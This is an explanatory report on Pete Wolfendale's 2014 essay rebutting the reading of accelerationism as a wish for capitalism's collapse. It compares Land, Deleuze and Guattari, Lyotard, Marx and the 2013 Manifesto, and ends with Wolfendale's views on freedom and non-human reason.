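# Pete Wolfendale's Essay "So, Accelerationism, What's All That About?" and How It Sorts the Accelerationist Camps

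## What is the essay, and what was it written to correct?

"So, Accelerationism, What's All That About?" is a 2014 blog essay by the British philosopher Pete Wolfendale about accelerationism, a family of views on which some process at work in capitalist modernity should go faster. Accelerationists disagree, often bitterly, about which process that is and where it should lead. People new to the word tend to assume that accelerationists want to make capitalism worse so that it destroys itself. Wolfendale wrote the essay to correct this assumption, which this report calls the collapse reading.

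Wolfendale works mostly outside universities. Urbanomic's *Peter Wolfendale* page describes him as an independent philosopher in the North East of England who considers himself a heretical Platonist, an unorthodox Kantian and a minimalist Hegelian, and is equally happy to be called a "rationalist". A profile at The New Centre, an online school, connects that rationalism with the American philosopher Robert Brandom, who holds that a statement's meaning lies in what it follows from and what follows from it. Wolfendale was not neutral, since in the summer of 2014 he ran a conference on rationalism in Berlin with the philosopher Reza Negarestani, who has a text in the anthology that the essay defends. The feminist collective Laboria Cuboniks recalls in *New Vectors from Xenofeminism* that it began there.

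### From Paris to Warwick

Most accelerationist ideas are older than the word "accelerationism". After the revolts of May 1968, several French thinkers on the left lost patience with the traditional socialist hope of rational state planning. Gilles Deleuze, a philosopher, and Félix Guattari, a psychoanalyst, published *Anti-Oedipus* in 1972, and Jean-François Lyotard followed with *Libidinal Economy* in 1974. In the 2015 review *A Marxist heresy?*, David Cunningham writes that they all expected desire to be freed through the radicalisation of forces already loose inside capitalism, which older socialists had wanted to regulate.

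One passage of *Anti-Oedipus* appears in nearly every account of accelerationism. In it, Deleuze and Guattari ask which path is revolutionary. Poor countries could withdraw from the world market, as the economist Samir Amin advised. Or one could go further into the movement of the market and "accelerate the process", a phrase Deleuze and Guattari took from Nietzsche. The process they had in mind is called deterritorialisation.

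Suppose a village cooks a certain dish once a year, for one feast, and only the older women know the recipe. Custom settles who makes it, when, and for whom. Then a company starts selling it frozen. Now anyone can eat it on any day, and the recipe no longer ties anybody to the feast or the kitchen. This loosening of a fixed social arrangement is deterritorialisation. But the dish soon acquires a price, a trademark and a place on the supermarket shelf, and the company's lawyers guard the recipe more closely than the women did. In this second movement, which Deleuze and Guattari call reterritorialisation, the market fixes in a new form what it had just set free.

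The same double movement occurs in whole governments. In a 2013 essay for the art journal e-flux, Alex Williams, who co-wrote the accelerationist manifesto of the same year, pointed to the Thatcher and Reagan years, when economic deregulation coexisted comfortably with a revival of pseudo-Victorian family and religious values.

Land also explains the idea in engineering terms in *A Quick and Dirty Introduction to Accelerationism* (2017). He compares territorialisation, the fixing of things in place, to a thermostat, which keeps a room at one temperature by correcting every drift. In deterritorialisation, each drift produces more drift and the process runs away. Land calls this "the only thing accelerationism has ever really talked about." He is a partisan, but his summary is useful for judging the collapse reading. A process of loosening might bring an economic system down, but it might equally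 strengthen the system or turn it into something nobody has a name for.

These ideas reached Britain through Nick Land. In the 1990s he and Sadie Plant were at the centre of the Cybernetic Culture Research Unit (CCRU), a collective at Warwick University that read French theory alongside cyberpunk novels and rave music. The setting had changed since 1968, as Soviet communism had just fallen and there seemed to be no alternative to the market. Deleuze and Guattari had ultimately advised care, as Williams notes in e-flux, but Land wanted deterritorialisation without limit and thought capitalism would deliver it. The CCRU still envisaged a future beyond capitalism, promising, in a line that Cunningham quotes, "a cybernetic offensive capitalism could no longer control", but Land abandoned that prospect in his later work. The group had dissolved by the early 2000s.

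### "The worse the better"

The novelist Roger Zelazny used the word "accelerationism" in *Lord of Light* in 1967, but the British critic Benjamin Noys made it a name for this strand of philosophy, and he meant it critically. He popularized the term between about 2008 and 2010, when the debate still took place mostly on blogs, and used it in his book *The Persistence of the Negative* (2010).

Noys began from Marx's remark that "the real barrier of capitalist production is capital itself". Marx meant, roughly, that the pursuit of profit keeps creating obstacles to profit, including crises. On Noys's account, Deleuze, Guattari, Lyotard and (for a time in the 1970s) Jean Baudrillard replied that "we must crash through this barrier by turning capitalism against itself". On this view, if capitalism creates the forces that dissolve it, radicals should side with those forces, and so with more capitalism.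 Noys called this an exotic variant of *la politique du pire*, the strategy of welcoming bad news because it brings the crisis nearer, and summarized it as "the worse the better".

The slogan is good but ambiguous. "Worse" could mean that religions, trades, families and manners dissolve faster, which would horrify a conservative but fascinated Lyotard. It could also mean that wages fall and people have less to eat, until they revolt. Noys's French authors were mainly interested in dissolution, but someone who knows only the slogan will probably think it refers to poverty.

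The charge that accelerationism seeks capitalism's collapse has some basis in the texts of the 1970s. In Cunningham's summary of Noys, the French programme was to radicalise capitalism's own forces so as to "exacerbate [it] to the point of collapse". Noys could draw on Lyotard, who wrote in 1972 that if capitalism were to perish it would do so "through excess". Whether the charge fits anyone who later took up the name is a separate question, and the trouble started when people applied it to them too.

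Five years after the essay, Wolfendale directly blamed Noys's slogan "the worse the better" for two misconceptions about accelerationism, that it aims to hasten revolution and that it aims to intensify the contradictions of capitalism. He and Trafford make this claim in *Alien Vectors* (2019), a collection of essays that began as an issue of the journal *Angelaki*. The claim doesn't show that he held this view when he wrote the essay.

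Noys himself now describes the movement differently. In *The Corpse of Accelerationism*, Noys (2025) defines it as a cultural movement that embraces technology and abstract thinking "to punch through to a postcapitalist future", which doesn't require anything to get worse first. But he doesn't apologise for the misunderstandings, and insists that they grew out of ambiguities and tensions in accelerationism itself.

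### The insult becomes a name

The cultural critic Mark Fisher, who had belonged to the CCRU, seems to have been the one who adopted Noys's insult as a name for his own position. The *U/Acc Primer*, a reading list on a later current called unconditional accelerationism, credits him with this, adding a cautious "apparently". Fisher thought capitalism had broken up the fixed ranks of feudal society but then rebuilt them as classes, leaving the escape half made. He wanted to speed up the breaking of ranks, which capitalism "cannot but obstruct". He ruled out speeding up everything at once "in the hope that capitalism will thereby collapse". The correction was therefore already circulating among people who used the word approvingly.

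Williams had been working towards something similar since 2008 on his blog, Splintering Bone Ashes. Other people called it "post-Landianism" at the time, according to Xenogothic's blog essay *This Great Society is Going Smash* (2020), which finds little difference between those early arguments and unconditional accelerationism. Nick Srnicek co-founded another blog, Speculative Heresy. The interview in Fillip's *Speed Trials* records that both men came from speculative realism, a philosophical movement whose members wanted to return to talking about reality as it is apart from human access to it.

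"#Accelerate: Manifesto for an Accelerationist Politics", published in May 2013, claimed the word "accelerationism" for the left. It argued that political imagination had stalled and that "the future has been cancelled". It called on the left to recover its own accelerationist tendency and use the technology and infrastructure capitalism had built to reach post-capitalism, a later economic order that would keep capitalism's technical gains. This position is now known as left-accelerationism.

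Cunningham points out that the French accelerationism of the 1970s drew on the *Communist Manifesto* of 1848, where under capitalism "all that is solid melts into air". Williams and Srnicek rely instead on the 1859 Preface, where Marx argues that at a certain stage the existing relations of production become "fetters" on the productive forces. Noys coined his slogan with the earlier idea in mind, that capitalism dissolves existing social forms. If capitalism now holds technology back, as the Preface suggests, someone who wants to free technology has no obvious reason to want everything to get worse.

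Urbanomic in Falmouth and Merve in Berlin jointly published *#Accelerate: The Accelerationist Reader* a year later, edited by Robin Mackay (now Maya B. Kronic) and Armen Avanessian. The 536-page anthology began with Marx's "Fragment on Machines" and Samuel Butler's *Erewhon*, followed by Thorstein Veblen, the feminist Shulamith Firestone, the French writers, and then Land and the CCRU. It ended with the 2013 Manifesto, responses to it and other new work. In *Artificial reason*, a review of Wolfendale's most recent book, Newson (2026) remembers the anthology as presenting "that rare thing, a novel 'ism' with a coherent genealogy".

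It is doubtful how coherent this history is, since the editors were building a past for a movement that had carried its name for only a few years. Xenogothic's *Nowhere Fast* (2023) complains that attempts to give accelerationism a history mostly let in "slippery retcons", revisions of the backstory to suit the latest instalment. The volume also left out Noys, whose own book on the subject, *Malign Velocities*, appeared around the same time. A reviewer in 2014 therefore faced a very long book whose contributors wanted incompatible things, and the handiest short description of them all came from Noys, their chief opponent.

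### Harris's review and Wolfendale's reply

Malcolm Harris, an American writer, reviewed the anthology for the online magazine *The New Inquiry* under the title "Turn Down For What?". He attributed the pure form of the collapse reading to the whole collection, saying its premise was that exploitation will end by exposing the owners as parasites and provoking their expropriation, so the thing to do is to "speed the system toward its inevitable doom".

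The lines Wolfendale quotes don't mention Noys, and they base the conclusion on Marx's argument that workers receive a shrinking share of growing wealth. At most, the slogan had made that conclusion sound familiar.

Wolfendale posted his reply on a blog. An early citation gives the blog's name as Dialectical Insurgency and the year as 2014, but he is usually associated with a different blog, Deontologistics. Other evidence supports the year: the essay answers a review of a book published in 2014, and the *U/Acc Primer*, written about ten years after the 2008 financial crisis, describes the post as four years old. The Primer's blogger had just published a "grumpy" complaint about the same mistake and was struck that Wolfendale sounded just as exasperated. The Primer reproduces the essay's opening, which consists of the quotation from Harris and about 450 words of reply.

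Wolfendale begins his reply by writing that the position Harris describes "is not a position that anyone has ever held", a point he credits Williams with having made before. He soon concedes that some people may have held it, and that some of them may now call themselves accelerationists. He therefore limits his claim to the contributors to the *Reader*, none of whom, he says, has ever held it. This narrower claim is much easier to check, since readers can consult the anthology.

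From there he goes through the candidates by question and answer, starting with the likeliest, Nick Land ("Not even Nick Land? No. Not even Nick Land."), then Deleuze and Guattari, Srnicek and Williams, and Marx. He spends longer on Marx because of the word "contradiction", which in Marxist usage means a conflict built into an economic system, such as the one between owners and workers, that is supposed to drive the system's change or downfall. Wolfendale calls the question of how much weight Marx himself put on contradictions a "hermeneutic hornets' nest" and doesn't try to settle it. He argues that Harris's conclusion fails even on the most deterministic reading of Marx.

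After the list, Wolfendale turns to what worries the left-accelerationists of his own day, which is close to the opposite of what Harris supposed. They had watched neoliberalism re-establish itself after 2008, when everyone could see its failures, and concluded that capitalism will not destroy itself once "the mask slips". They also thought that some kinds of doom, including environmental breakdown, were quite likely unless people planned and acted to prevent them. On this account, their politics exists to avert collapse. Wolfendale then repeats his main point that accelerationists disagree severely about what to accelerate, but it is not contradictions, and the transition they are aiming at "is not societal collapse".

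## Do accelerationists want capitalism to collapse?

Harris's account of the anthology is only a few lines long, but it contains a complete argument. Put in order, the lines that the *U/Acc Primer* reproduces come to this:

1. Capitalism cuts the cost of keeping a worker alive to a minimum.
2. Total wealth grows while the workers' share of it shrinks.
3. Eventually people can see that the owners are parasites.
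4. The workers take back from the owners what the owners took from them.
5. So nobody should try to slow the process down, and the thing to do is to speed the system towards its doom.

Steps 1 to 4 are predictions and step 5 is advice. A doctor may be sure that a fever will break after it peaks without wanting to raise the patient's temperature. To get from the predictions to the advice, a person must also believe that harsher exploitation brings the uprising sooner and that no gentler route leads there. Neither belief appears in Harris's summary, and the first may be wrong, since harsher exploitation might just leave workers too tired and frightened to organise. "Doom" is also an odd word for step 4, because a factory can keep running after it changes hands.

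Wolfendale was sensible to limit his denial to the contributors to the *Reader*, if only because some far-right groups that now use the name hope for social collapse. Harris's own chain of reasoning is harder to find in real life. Something close to it appears in a novel that the critic Steven Shaviro describes in *No Speed Limit*, a short introduction to accelerationism. The novel invents a school of Marxists who help markets spread everywhere.

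Even Wolfendale's narrower claim has two parts. He says that accelerationists don't want to accelerate contradictions and that they aren't aiming at collapse. Each part needs its own evidence, because someone could want capitalism to collapse for reasons unrelated to contradictions.

Wolfendale was also defending a book he had helped to make. In *#ACCELERATE#*, Mackay and Avanessian thank him for his part in their introduction and call his contributions "crucial". They write that accelerationists do not wait for capitalism's "demise at the hands of its own contradictions", and they treat *la politique du pire* as a caricature. The publisher's description of the book was less careful. The copy posted by plawiuk (2021) in *#Accelerate* omits the clause about contradictions and says accelerationists want to "accelerate and exacerbate" capitalism's uprooting and alienating tendencies. Anyone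 who knew only the description could easily have taken "exacerbate" in Harris's sense.

### Land wants more capitalism

According to Wolfendale, Nick Land likes capitalism and wants to accelerate it, but he doesn't expect its contradictions to make it collapse.

Land's own writing supports this. Land describes capitalism as a feedback circuit in which commerce and industry "mutually excite each other in a runaway process". For example, a mill sells cloth and buys a better loom with the money. The new loom makes cheaper cloth, which more people buy, and the mill spends that money on an even better loom. The loop doesn't need a revolt, and a revolt would probably interrupt it. Mills often go bankrupt, but Land follows the economist Joseph Schumpeter in treating such failures as creative destruction, which clears out old capital and makes room for new. He thinks that "capital revolutionizes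 itself more thoroughly than any extrinsic 'revolution' possibly could", which implies that a socialist revolution would produce less upheaval than the market already does.

"Teleoplexy", the newest of Land's pieces in the *Reader*, takes the same line against the left-accelerationists in the volume. Mackay and Avanessian summarize it in their introduction as arguing that "acceleration" can only refer to feedback through market prices, and that the state and politics hold this feedback back. On this view, the planning that left-accelerationists call for would slow acceleration down.

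Land expects human control to end. In "Circuitries", a 1992 essay reprinted in the *Reader*, he calls it "utterly superstitious" to suppose that humans will dominate culture on Earth for centuries more. He thought artificial intelligence might overtake biological intelligence within a few decades, and that thinking would then migrate from people into machines. By 2017 he was describing mankind as capital's "temporary host". The article *Is there a Future for Accelerationism* sums up Land's phase of the movement as "the acceleration, rather than the critique, of capitalism's disintegration of society". Harris, by contrast, describes a breakdown of capitalism itself.

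Wolfendale concedes in a parenthesis that Land's vision might look like doom to everyone but Land. The concession matters because Wolfendale goes on to say that the transition accelerationists want "is not societal collapse". That is hard to square with Land, who looks forward to the end of human culture. In "Meltdown", a 1990s text that is not in the *Reader*, Land pictures the old rich countries close to collapse as they struggle to stop the machines. Wolfendale's claim holds for Land only if it is about the collapse of capitalism.

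### Deleuze and Guattari on why crises don't kill it

The "accelerate the process" passage in *Anti-Oedipus* is more tentative than its reputation suggests. Deleuze and Guattari ask which path is revolutionary and immediately add, "Is there one?" They dismiss Amin's answer as a revival of the fascist "economic solution", but they recommend their own only because the "flows" capitalism has released are perhaps not yet deterritorialised enough. In the fragment they borrow from, Nietzsche writes that the levelling of European man should not be checked and should even be hastened. He was describing a cultural process, not an economic crash. Deleuze and Guattari don't say where their process leads either, and the passage ends with the remark that "we haven't seen anything yet".

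Wolfendale rests his case about Deleuze and Guattari on another of their lines, that "nothing has ever died of contradictions". The reasoning behind it directly counters Harris's steps 3 and 4. In their account, capitalism works by adding rules, which they call axioms, and it can always add another. Suppose a wave of strikes intensifies the conflict between workers and owners, and the government responds with a minimum wage and unemployment insurance. The conflict was real, but it led to new rules that give workers more to spend in the shops. Mackay and Avanessian conclude that crises are a continuing source of capitalist productivity. If so, anyone who makes a crisis worse to end capitalism may be helping it.

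The French communist Jacques Camatte, whom the *Reader* also includes though he is hardly an accelerationist, reached a similar conclusion and was appalled by it. Marx had expected human productive powers to outgrow the capitalism that developed them. Camatte argued that those powers, including human labour, now existed only for capital, so the decisive crisis would never come. He loathed capitalism and wanted people to reject everything capitalist history had produced and "leave this world".

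Deleuze and Guattari thus strongly support Wolfendale on contradictions. They support him less on the goal of acceleration, which they left open, as does his own wording ("whatever end they aim to accelerate it towards").

### What the Manifesto asks for

Williams and Srnicek think capitalism is failing, but they present its failure as an emergency. They begin the Manifesto by warning that energy and water are running out, with the prospect of mass starvation and new wars, while governments respond to the financial crisis with austerity. They also take the automation of work, including intellectual work, as evidence that capitalism is in a long-term crisis and will soon be unable to maintain living standards even for the former middle classes of rich countries.

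They complain that capitalism has become too slow. They regard it as the most advanced economic system of its time, but think it has stagnated and now holds technology back. Williams had written in e-flux that the engine Land relied on "has run dry" and that "capital alone will not deliver" a radically new society. The Manifesto is just as critical of the left, which it argues has retreated into "folk politics", meaning local projects, direct action and a distrust of all hierarchy. They propose to build up expertise instead, including economic modelling in the style of Project Cybersyn, the computer network through which Chile tried to manage its economy in the early 1970s. Their three general demands are a new intellectual infrastructure, far-reaching media reform and the rebuilding of class power. They also want some legitimate authority from above, under collective control, alongside more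 horizontal forms of organisation. They think progress could then resume, and hope it would eventually take humans beyond the Earth and their present bodies.

In their "Manifesto for an Accelerationist Politics", Alex Williams and Nick Srnicek write that the material platform of neoliberalism "does not need to be destroyed" and should serve as a springboard to post-capitalism. This is the clearest evidence that they don't want capitalism to collapse, because they plan to take over existing infrastructure, such as power stations and logistics software, and so have every reason to keep it working.

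Wolfendale goes a little further and says that Srnicek and Williams "explicitly refuse" to see the change as a dialectical sublation, a term from Hegel for the way a conflict breaks up an old order and carries part of it into a new one. The springboard passage fits his description, though it concerns infrastructure and doesn't mention dialectics. Their thinking still includes a contradiction in the Marxist sense, the clash between technology and its "fetters", which they take from Marx's 1859 Preface. But they want to remove the fetters, and tightening them would work against that aim.

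Cunningham noticed a problem with this answer. In *A Marxist heresy?* he argues that the key term in the Manifesto is "repurposing", and that speeding up and steering are different things. The collapse reading at least explained how going faster would lead out of capitalism, because the system would break down. Without that breakdown, acceleration might simply produce more capitalism, so Williams and Srnicek have to rely on planning and political organisation to get beyond it. Those are familiar socialist tools, and it isn't obvious how much acceleration adds to them.

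### Marx votes for free trade

Wolfendale argues that even a strictly determinist Marx could believe that expropriation will happen on its own and still reject the advice to hasten capitalism's collapse. He treats this as clear and doesn't elaborate.

The *Reader* contains one text by Marx, the "Fragment on Machines" from 1858, and it fits this description quite well. Marx argues that capitalists are under pressure to reduce the labour they need, so they install machinery, and production comes to depend less on hours worked and more on science and society's accumulated knowledge. Yet profit still rests on what Marx calls "the theft of labour time". By making labour less important, capital undermines its own basis and "works toward its own dissolution". Marx expects this contradiction to matter, but in his account the pressure comes from growing productive power, whereas in Harris's it comes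 from a shrinking slice of the pie. Marx also thought that the machines could outlive their capitalist use, so the economic relations would dissolve while the technology remained. He describes the tendency without urging anybody to make life worse to help it along.

Marx had been less restrained ten years earlier, in an 1848 speech on free trade. He said that protective tariffs were conservative, while free trade was destructive, breaking up old nationalities and pushing the antagonism between workers and owners "to the extreme point". Because free trade "hastens the social revolution", he said he favoured it "in this revolutionary sense alone".

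This is very close to the inference Wolfendale says Marx would reject. Marx takes a conflict built into capitalism and supports a policy because it will sharpen that conflict. His position differs in that he was choosing between two capitalist policies, which is more modest than wanting exploitation to get worse in general. The word "alone" also suggests that he saw no other merit in free trade, and he was looking forward to a revolution, which he wouldn't have called doom. But this is about as strong a quotation as an opponent of the essay could find, and Land later cited the speech as an anticipation of accelerationism.

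The speech isn't in the *Reader*, whose contents list and list of sources give only the "Fragment" for Marx. But Wolfendale wrote that nobody in the *Reader* "has ever held" the position. That is a claim about the contributors, and Marx is one of them, so the speech still counts against it. The claim has to be narrowed again, to cover only the texts in the book.

### Lyotard's "more liquid liquidation"

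Wolfendale's list omits Jean-François Lyotard, although the *Reader* includes three pieces by him, as many as by Land. In one of them, "Energumen Capitalism", a 1972 review of *Anti-Oedipus*, Lyotard argues that a bad conscience will not end capitalism. "Excess" might end it, through an energy that keeps pushing past its own limits. He writes that "destruction can only come from an even more liquid liquidation", meaning the dissolving of customs, trades, creeds and obligations. He saw signs of this in the restless youth movements of the time, whose members had desires that no employer or party could use.

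It is hard to read this as anything but a hope that capitalism will dissolve itself by going further in its own direction. Lyotard deliberately blurred the line between forecasting a process and urging it on. Mackay and Avanessian concede that earlier accelerationism had involved a conviction "in the possible imminent collapse of capitalism", which they contrast with the more sober movement of 2014.

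Even so, Lyotard gives Harris's argument little support. He rejected the idea of an exploited class realizing that it suffers an injustice. In *Libidinal Economy* he notoriously claimed that English workers enjoyed the destruction of their bodies and villages in the mines and foundries. If they enjoyed it, more of it would not drive them to revolt, and Harris's argument fails at step 3. Gilles Lipovetsky, in a 1976 text also included in the *Reader*, took Lyotard's position further and left out the collapse. He held that revolutionary actions do not aim to overthrow capital, which "has never ceased to be revolutionary", but should complete its rhythm.

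The table compares these positions. E marks entries from Wolfendale's essay, and T marks entries from the authors' own texts.

| Author | What goes faster | By what mechanism | Towards what |
|---|---|---|---|
| Land | Capitalism itself (E) | Commerce and industry feed each other without a brake (T) | Machine intelligence that supersedes humans (T) |
| Deleuze and Guattari | Deterritorialisation (E) | Going further into the movement of the market (T) | Left open (E, T) |
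| Srnicek and Williams | Technology that capitalism holds back (T) | Planning, and repurposing existing infrastructure (T) | Post-capitalism (E, T) |
| Marx, in the 1848 speech | Conflict between workers and owners (T) | Free trade (T) | Social revolution (T) |
| Lyotard, in the early 1970s | The dissolving of customs and obligations (T) | Desire that exceeds every limit capital sets (T) | The destruction of capitalism through excess (T) |

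Wolfendale mainly says what Deleuze and Guattari are not accelerating, and gives only a rough idea of what they are accelerating.

### The editors disagree

Armen Avanessian and his co-editor Kronic (then Mackay) have given opposite answers to this question. Avanessian has said that any accelerationist thought rests on the judgement that the contradictions of capitalism "must be countered by their own aggravation". Kronic agrees with Wolfendale. In a 2014 interview, Kronic called the "acceleration of contradictions" a misconception and said that no accelerationist author had advocated it.

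Their joint introduction contains a sentence much like Avanessian's, except that in it people should counter the "crimes, contradictions and absurdities of capitalism" with a progressive attitude towards its elements. This is milder advice, since it means taking up the machines, networks and scientific knowledge and asking what else they could do. Avanessian's own formula is to work on the contradictions themselves and make them sharper. He does say "countered", so perhaps he sees aggravating the contradictions as a way of getting past them and doesn't want a crash. But Avanessian, an editor of the book Wolfendale was defending, still seems to accept a form of the idea that Wolfendale had rejected when he denied that accelerationism is about accelerating contradictions "in any sense".

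The narrower claim mostly holds as a reply to Harris. The editors' summaries don't suggest that any contributor recommends making workers poorer so that they will revolt, and Deleuze and Guattari, Camatte and Lyotard all give reasons for thinking it wouldn't work. The claim holds best for the left-accelerationists of 2013 and 2014, whom Harris was reviewing as a current movement. It is weakest where Wolfendale generalises, since Lyotard did look forward to capitalism ending through its own excess, and Marx once backed a policy because it would bring class conflict to a head.

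## What does Wolfendale want to accelerate, and what does he reject in Nick Land?

In the part of the 2014 essay that the *U/Acc Primer* reproduces, Wolfendale hardly mentions what he would accelerate. His own answer comes from texts dated between 2018 and 2025, and nothing in the essay's opening shows that he had fully worked it out in 2014.

Wolfendale's essay collection *The Revenge of Reason* (2025), as quoted by Newson, defines accelerationism as the view that the passage from capitalism to post-capitalism should mirror the passage from feudalism to capitalism. Wolfendale sees both as "a complex process that can and should be accelerated", where others imagine a sudden break. Trafford and Wolfendale had already made this comparison in 2019, but only about left-accelerationism. They defined accelerationism in general more loosely, saying that all accelerationists want to speed up positive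 tendencies at the expense of negative ones, however much people disagree about which are which.

In 2014 Wolfendale treated Land as one of the canonical figures of accelerationism, and his 2019 formula easily covers him. The definition in his 2025 book doesn't, because Land isn't trying to reach post-capitalism. Either that definition describes only left accelerationism, or Wolfendale now excludes Land, his old opponent, from accelerationism altogether.

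### From labour service to the wage

The comparison with feudalism is easier to judge if we look at one institution, for example the duty to work for somebody else. In England around 1300, an unfree peasant might owe two or three days' work a week on the lord's own fields. Over the next two centuries, more and more lords took money instead. Peasants sold grain or worked for hire to get that money, and lords had to pay labourers to work their fields. By about 1600 serfdom had almost disappeared from England, though Parliament had never passed an act to abolish it.

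The end of serfdom looks a good deal like Wolfendale's complex process. The old order and the new one overlapped for generations, since money rents still went to the lord. People could also speed up the change or slow it down. When labourers were scarce after the Black Death and asked for higher wages, Parliament tried to freeze their pay with the Statute of Labourers of 1351. Anyone who wanted serfdom gone sooner could have fought that law or bargained for money rents, without making the serfs hungrier. So the analogy gives "acceleration" a meaning unrelated to the collapse reading.

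Today's counterpart would be the need to earn a wage. Trafford and Wolfendale point to *Inventing the Future*, a later book by Srnicek and Williams, which welcomes automation and demands a universal basic income, a regular payment to everyone, employed or not. The demand is "transitional", meaning an intermediate step. A cleaner with a basic income could turn down a bad shift, but she would still pay rent to a landlord and buy food in a supermarket. She would depend less on her wage, but most of capitalism would remain intact, much like a manor where the lord had started taking coins.

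English history may show that one economic order can turn into another piece by piece, but it doesn't show that anybody can plan the result. No peasant in 1400 was aiming at capitalism. Peasants wanted their time back, lords wanted cash, and the new order grew out of thousands of bargains between them. Left-accelerationists, by contrast, want to intervene deliberately to reach a chosen outcome.

The same pressures had different results in different places. East of the river Elbe, the growing grain trade gave landlords a reason to demand more forced labour, and serfdom became harsher just as it was fading in England. Historians still argue about why, but the strength of the lords clearly mattered. If that is right, speeding up automation before workers have any power may likewise make their conditions harsher.

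Wolfendale's contrast between a process and a break also looks too sharp. In August 1789, the French National Assembly voted in a single night to end feudal privileges. Wolfendale could plausibly answer that the vote only finished what a long process had prepared, but then the process seems to need sudden breaks too.

### What capitalism starts and then obstructs

Mark Fisher had used the same comparison in his 2012 essay "Postcapitalist Desire" and drew a gloomier lesson from it. The essay describes capitalism as an incomplete escape from feudal ranks. In the passage that the *U/Acc Primer* quotes, Fisher calls the escape "necessarily failed", so more capitalism could never complete it. His argument applies Deleuze and Guattari's double movement to the whole of modern history.

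Trafford and Wolfendale kept this structure in 2019, when they described left-accelerationism as an attempt to turn the "emancipatory tendencies of modernity" against capitalism, which has so far constrained them. On this view, capitalism and modernity are different things, and a person can favour one and oppose the other.

Free software is a good test case. Programmers in the free software movement invented "copyleft", a licence that lets anyone copy and change a program so long as the altered versions they distribute stay under the same terms. *Accelerate*, a blog essay from May 2020, retells the anthropologist Gabriella Coleman's account of what followed. The big technology companies tried to stop the movement by legal means, failed, and then joined it. IBM assigned several developers to work full time on Debian, a free operating system, which gave it influence over the project's direction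 and the benefit of unpaid work by hundreds of volunteers. Later, many programmers contributed to open projects largely to impress employers. Companies had found a way to make money from code that anyone was still free to copy.

Land would probably say that the companies improved the software and spread it further. Fisher's reader would say that a new way of cooperating had appeared and that business then turned it back into an ordinary career path. Both descriptions fit the facts, and it is hard to think of another fact about Debian that would decide between them.

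Fisher also wanted the left to stop conceding that capitalism has a monopoly on desire. Somebody can want a good phone without wanting the economic system that currently makes phones. *We Still Have a World to Win*, a scholarly essay on Fisher, interprets his proposal as a search for existing traces of a post-capitalist future. In *Prometheanism and Rationalism*, a chapter of the 2025 book, Wolfendale also starts with Fisher's idea of capitalist realism, the widespread inability to imagine any alternative to capitalism.

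The rule "accelerate what capitalism starts and then obstructs" needs a further standard for picking out the processes worth speeding up. Markets create a trade in counterfeit medicines, for example, and capitalist states suppress it with trademark law and customs officers, but no one should want more counterfeit medicine. Wolfendale's standard is freedom, which is also the point on which he disagrees most clearly with Land.

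### Land's capital is fast but not free

The opening of the 2014 essay contains little of the case against Land. *Accelerate* credits both Williams and a post by Wolfendale, whose title it doesn't give, with the argument that Land reads Deleuze and Guattari selectively, dwelling on how capitalism loosens things and neglecting how it fixes them again. On this left-wing reading, the creative energy comes from people acting together, and capital is parasitic on it.

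Williams (2013) had set out the case in detail in the e-flux essay *Escape Velocities*, a year before Wolfendale's post. Land had made capital the real agent of history, but Williams thought capital had stalled. Land could promise a thrilling alienation in the 1990s, but twenty years later Williams saw slightly better consumer gadgets and a good deal of boredom.

Williams also borrowed an objection from Ray Brassier, a philosopher close to Wolfendale who later wrote the preface to *The Revenge of Reason*. Land makes no firm distinction between thinking and everything else that happens in the world. But unlike a rain shower, a thought can be mistaken. If an inference is only one more event, nobody can say what makes a good inference better than a bad one, and Land has no way to argue for his own theory. Williams thought this left Land with little except the force of his prose.

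A third argument, which Williams took from Reza Negarestani, is weaker. Digital computers work in separate steps and round off their measurements, whereas nature is continuous. In complex systems tiny differences grow into large ones, so the rounding matters, and Land's runaway process supposedly can't happen on such machinery. Rounding does limit prediction, but it doesn't necessarily prevent runaway growth, just as debt still compounds when a bank rounds the interest to the nearest penny.

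The argument that mattered most to Williams concerned freedom. Land wants capital to be free in the negative sense, meaning free from interference. Williams wanted positive freedom, the ability to govern oneself by rules one has reasons to accept, even against one's own impulses. He therefore accused Land of confusing speed with acceleration. Just as a tram can go faster every year without leaving its rails, capital can move ever faster while its basic rule, accumulation for its own sake, never changes.

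Wolfendale's mature account of freedom sharpens this point. As Newson explains the 2025 book, Wolfendale thinks a system is free if it can set its own goals. He puts today's AI and non-human animals among the many systems that solve problems well but can't choose which problems to solve. Newson doesn't apply this test to Land, but under it Land's capital would be extremely intelligent and not free at all, because it has one goal and no way of evaluating it.

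So Wolfendale also can't treat people as disposable the way Land does. If machines that only pursue growth replaced humanity, the world would lose the beings we know of that can reconsider their goals. But he doesn't conclude that beings with this ability must always be human.

### Reason without the animal

Inhumanism is the view that reason need not stay human. The name does not imply cruelty. Trafford and Wolfendale described inhumanism in 2019 as an attempt to "extract the functional core of humanism" from the accidents of human biology and history. The "functional core" is what a reasoning being does, as opposed to the body that does it.

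Wolfendale (2018) gives the longer argument in *The Reformatting of Homo Sapiens*. For most of Western history, philosophers have pictured humans as rational animals. Modern science has made the animal part look less special, and critics in the humanities have shown how often "reason" meant the habits of European men with property. Wolfendale accepts much of this, then asks whether to keep the rational or the animal half of the picture.

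Critical posthumanists, such as the philosopher Rosi Braidotti, treat the animal side of humans as less bound to reason. They find agency in animals and even in matter, and distrust universal values. Wolfendale instead wants to make reason less dependent on our animal nature. In the published version, *The Reformatting of Homo Sapiens* (2019), he also faults transhumanists, who hope to enhance humans with technology and might seem closer to his position, for inheriting parts of humanism uncritically.

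Wolfendale's argument builds on Kant, who asked what it takes for something to count as responsible for getting things right, where Descartes had asked what kind of substance a mind is. Responsibility is a status, like being the treasurer of a club. A treasurer has to be able to keep the accounts and answer for them, but her biology doesn't matter. If being a rational subject is a status of this kind, anything with the right abilities could hold it.

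Wolfendale then has to explain how animals came to hold it. He starts with the simplest systems that process information. A plant's roots solve a problem when they find water through hormonal signals, but the plant has no map of the soil and no idea that there is a problem. He wants to explain how beings that can represent the world and choose their aims could develop from such drives, without assuming anything a biologist would reject. He thinks language and technology were mostly responsible, "formatting" our species somewhat as one formats a disk to hold files.

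Language matters because it lets people revise their aims without end. In Robert Brandom's account, which Wolfendale largely follows, people make claims, draw consequences from them, and have to give something up when the consequences clash. A woman who believes that promises bind her and that she may skip her brother's wedding, which she promised to attend, may have to drop one belief or find an exception. Newson stresses that, for Wolfendale, beings made of any material could play this game of giving and asking for reasons. On this view, an artificial general intelligence, a machine that can reason as broadly as people can, would be as autonomous as a human being.

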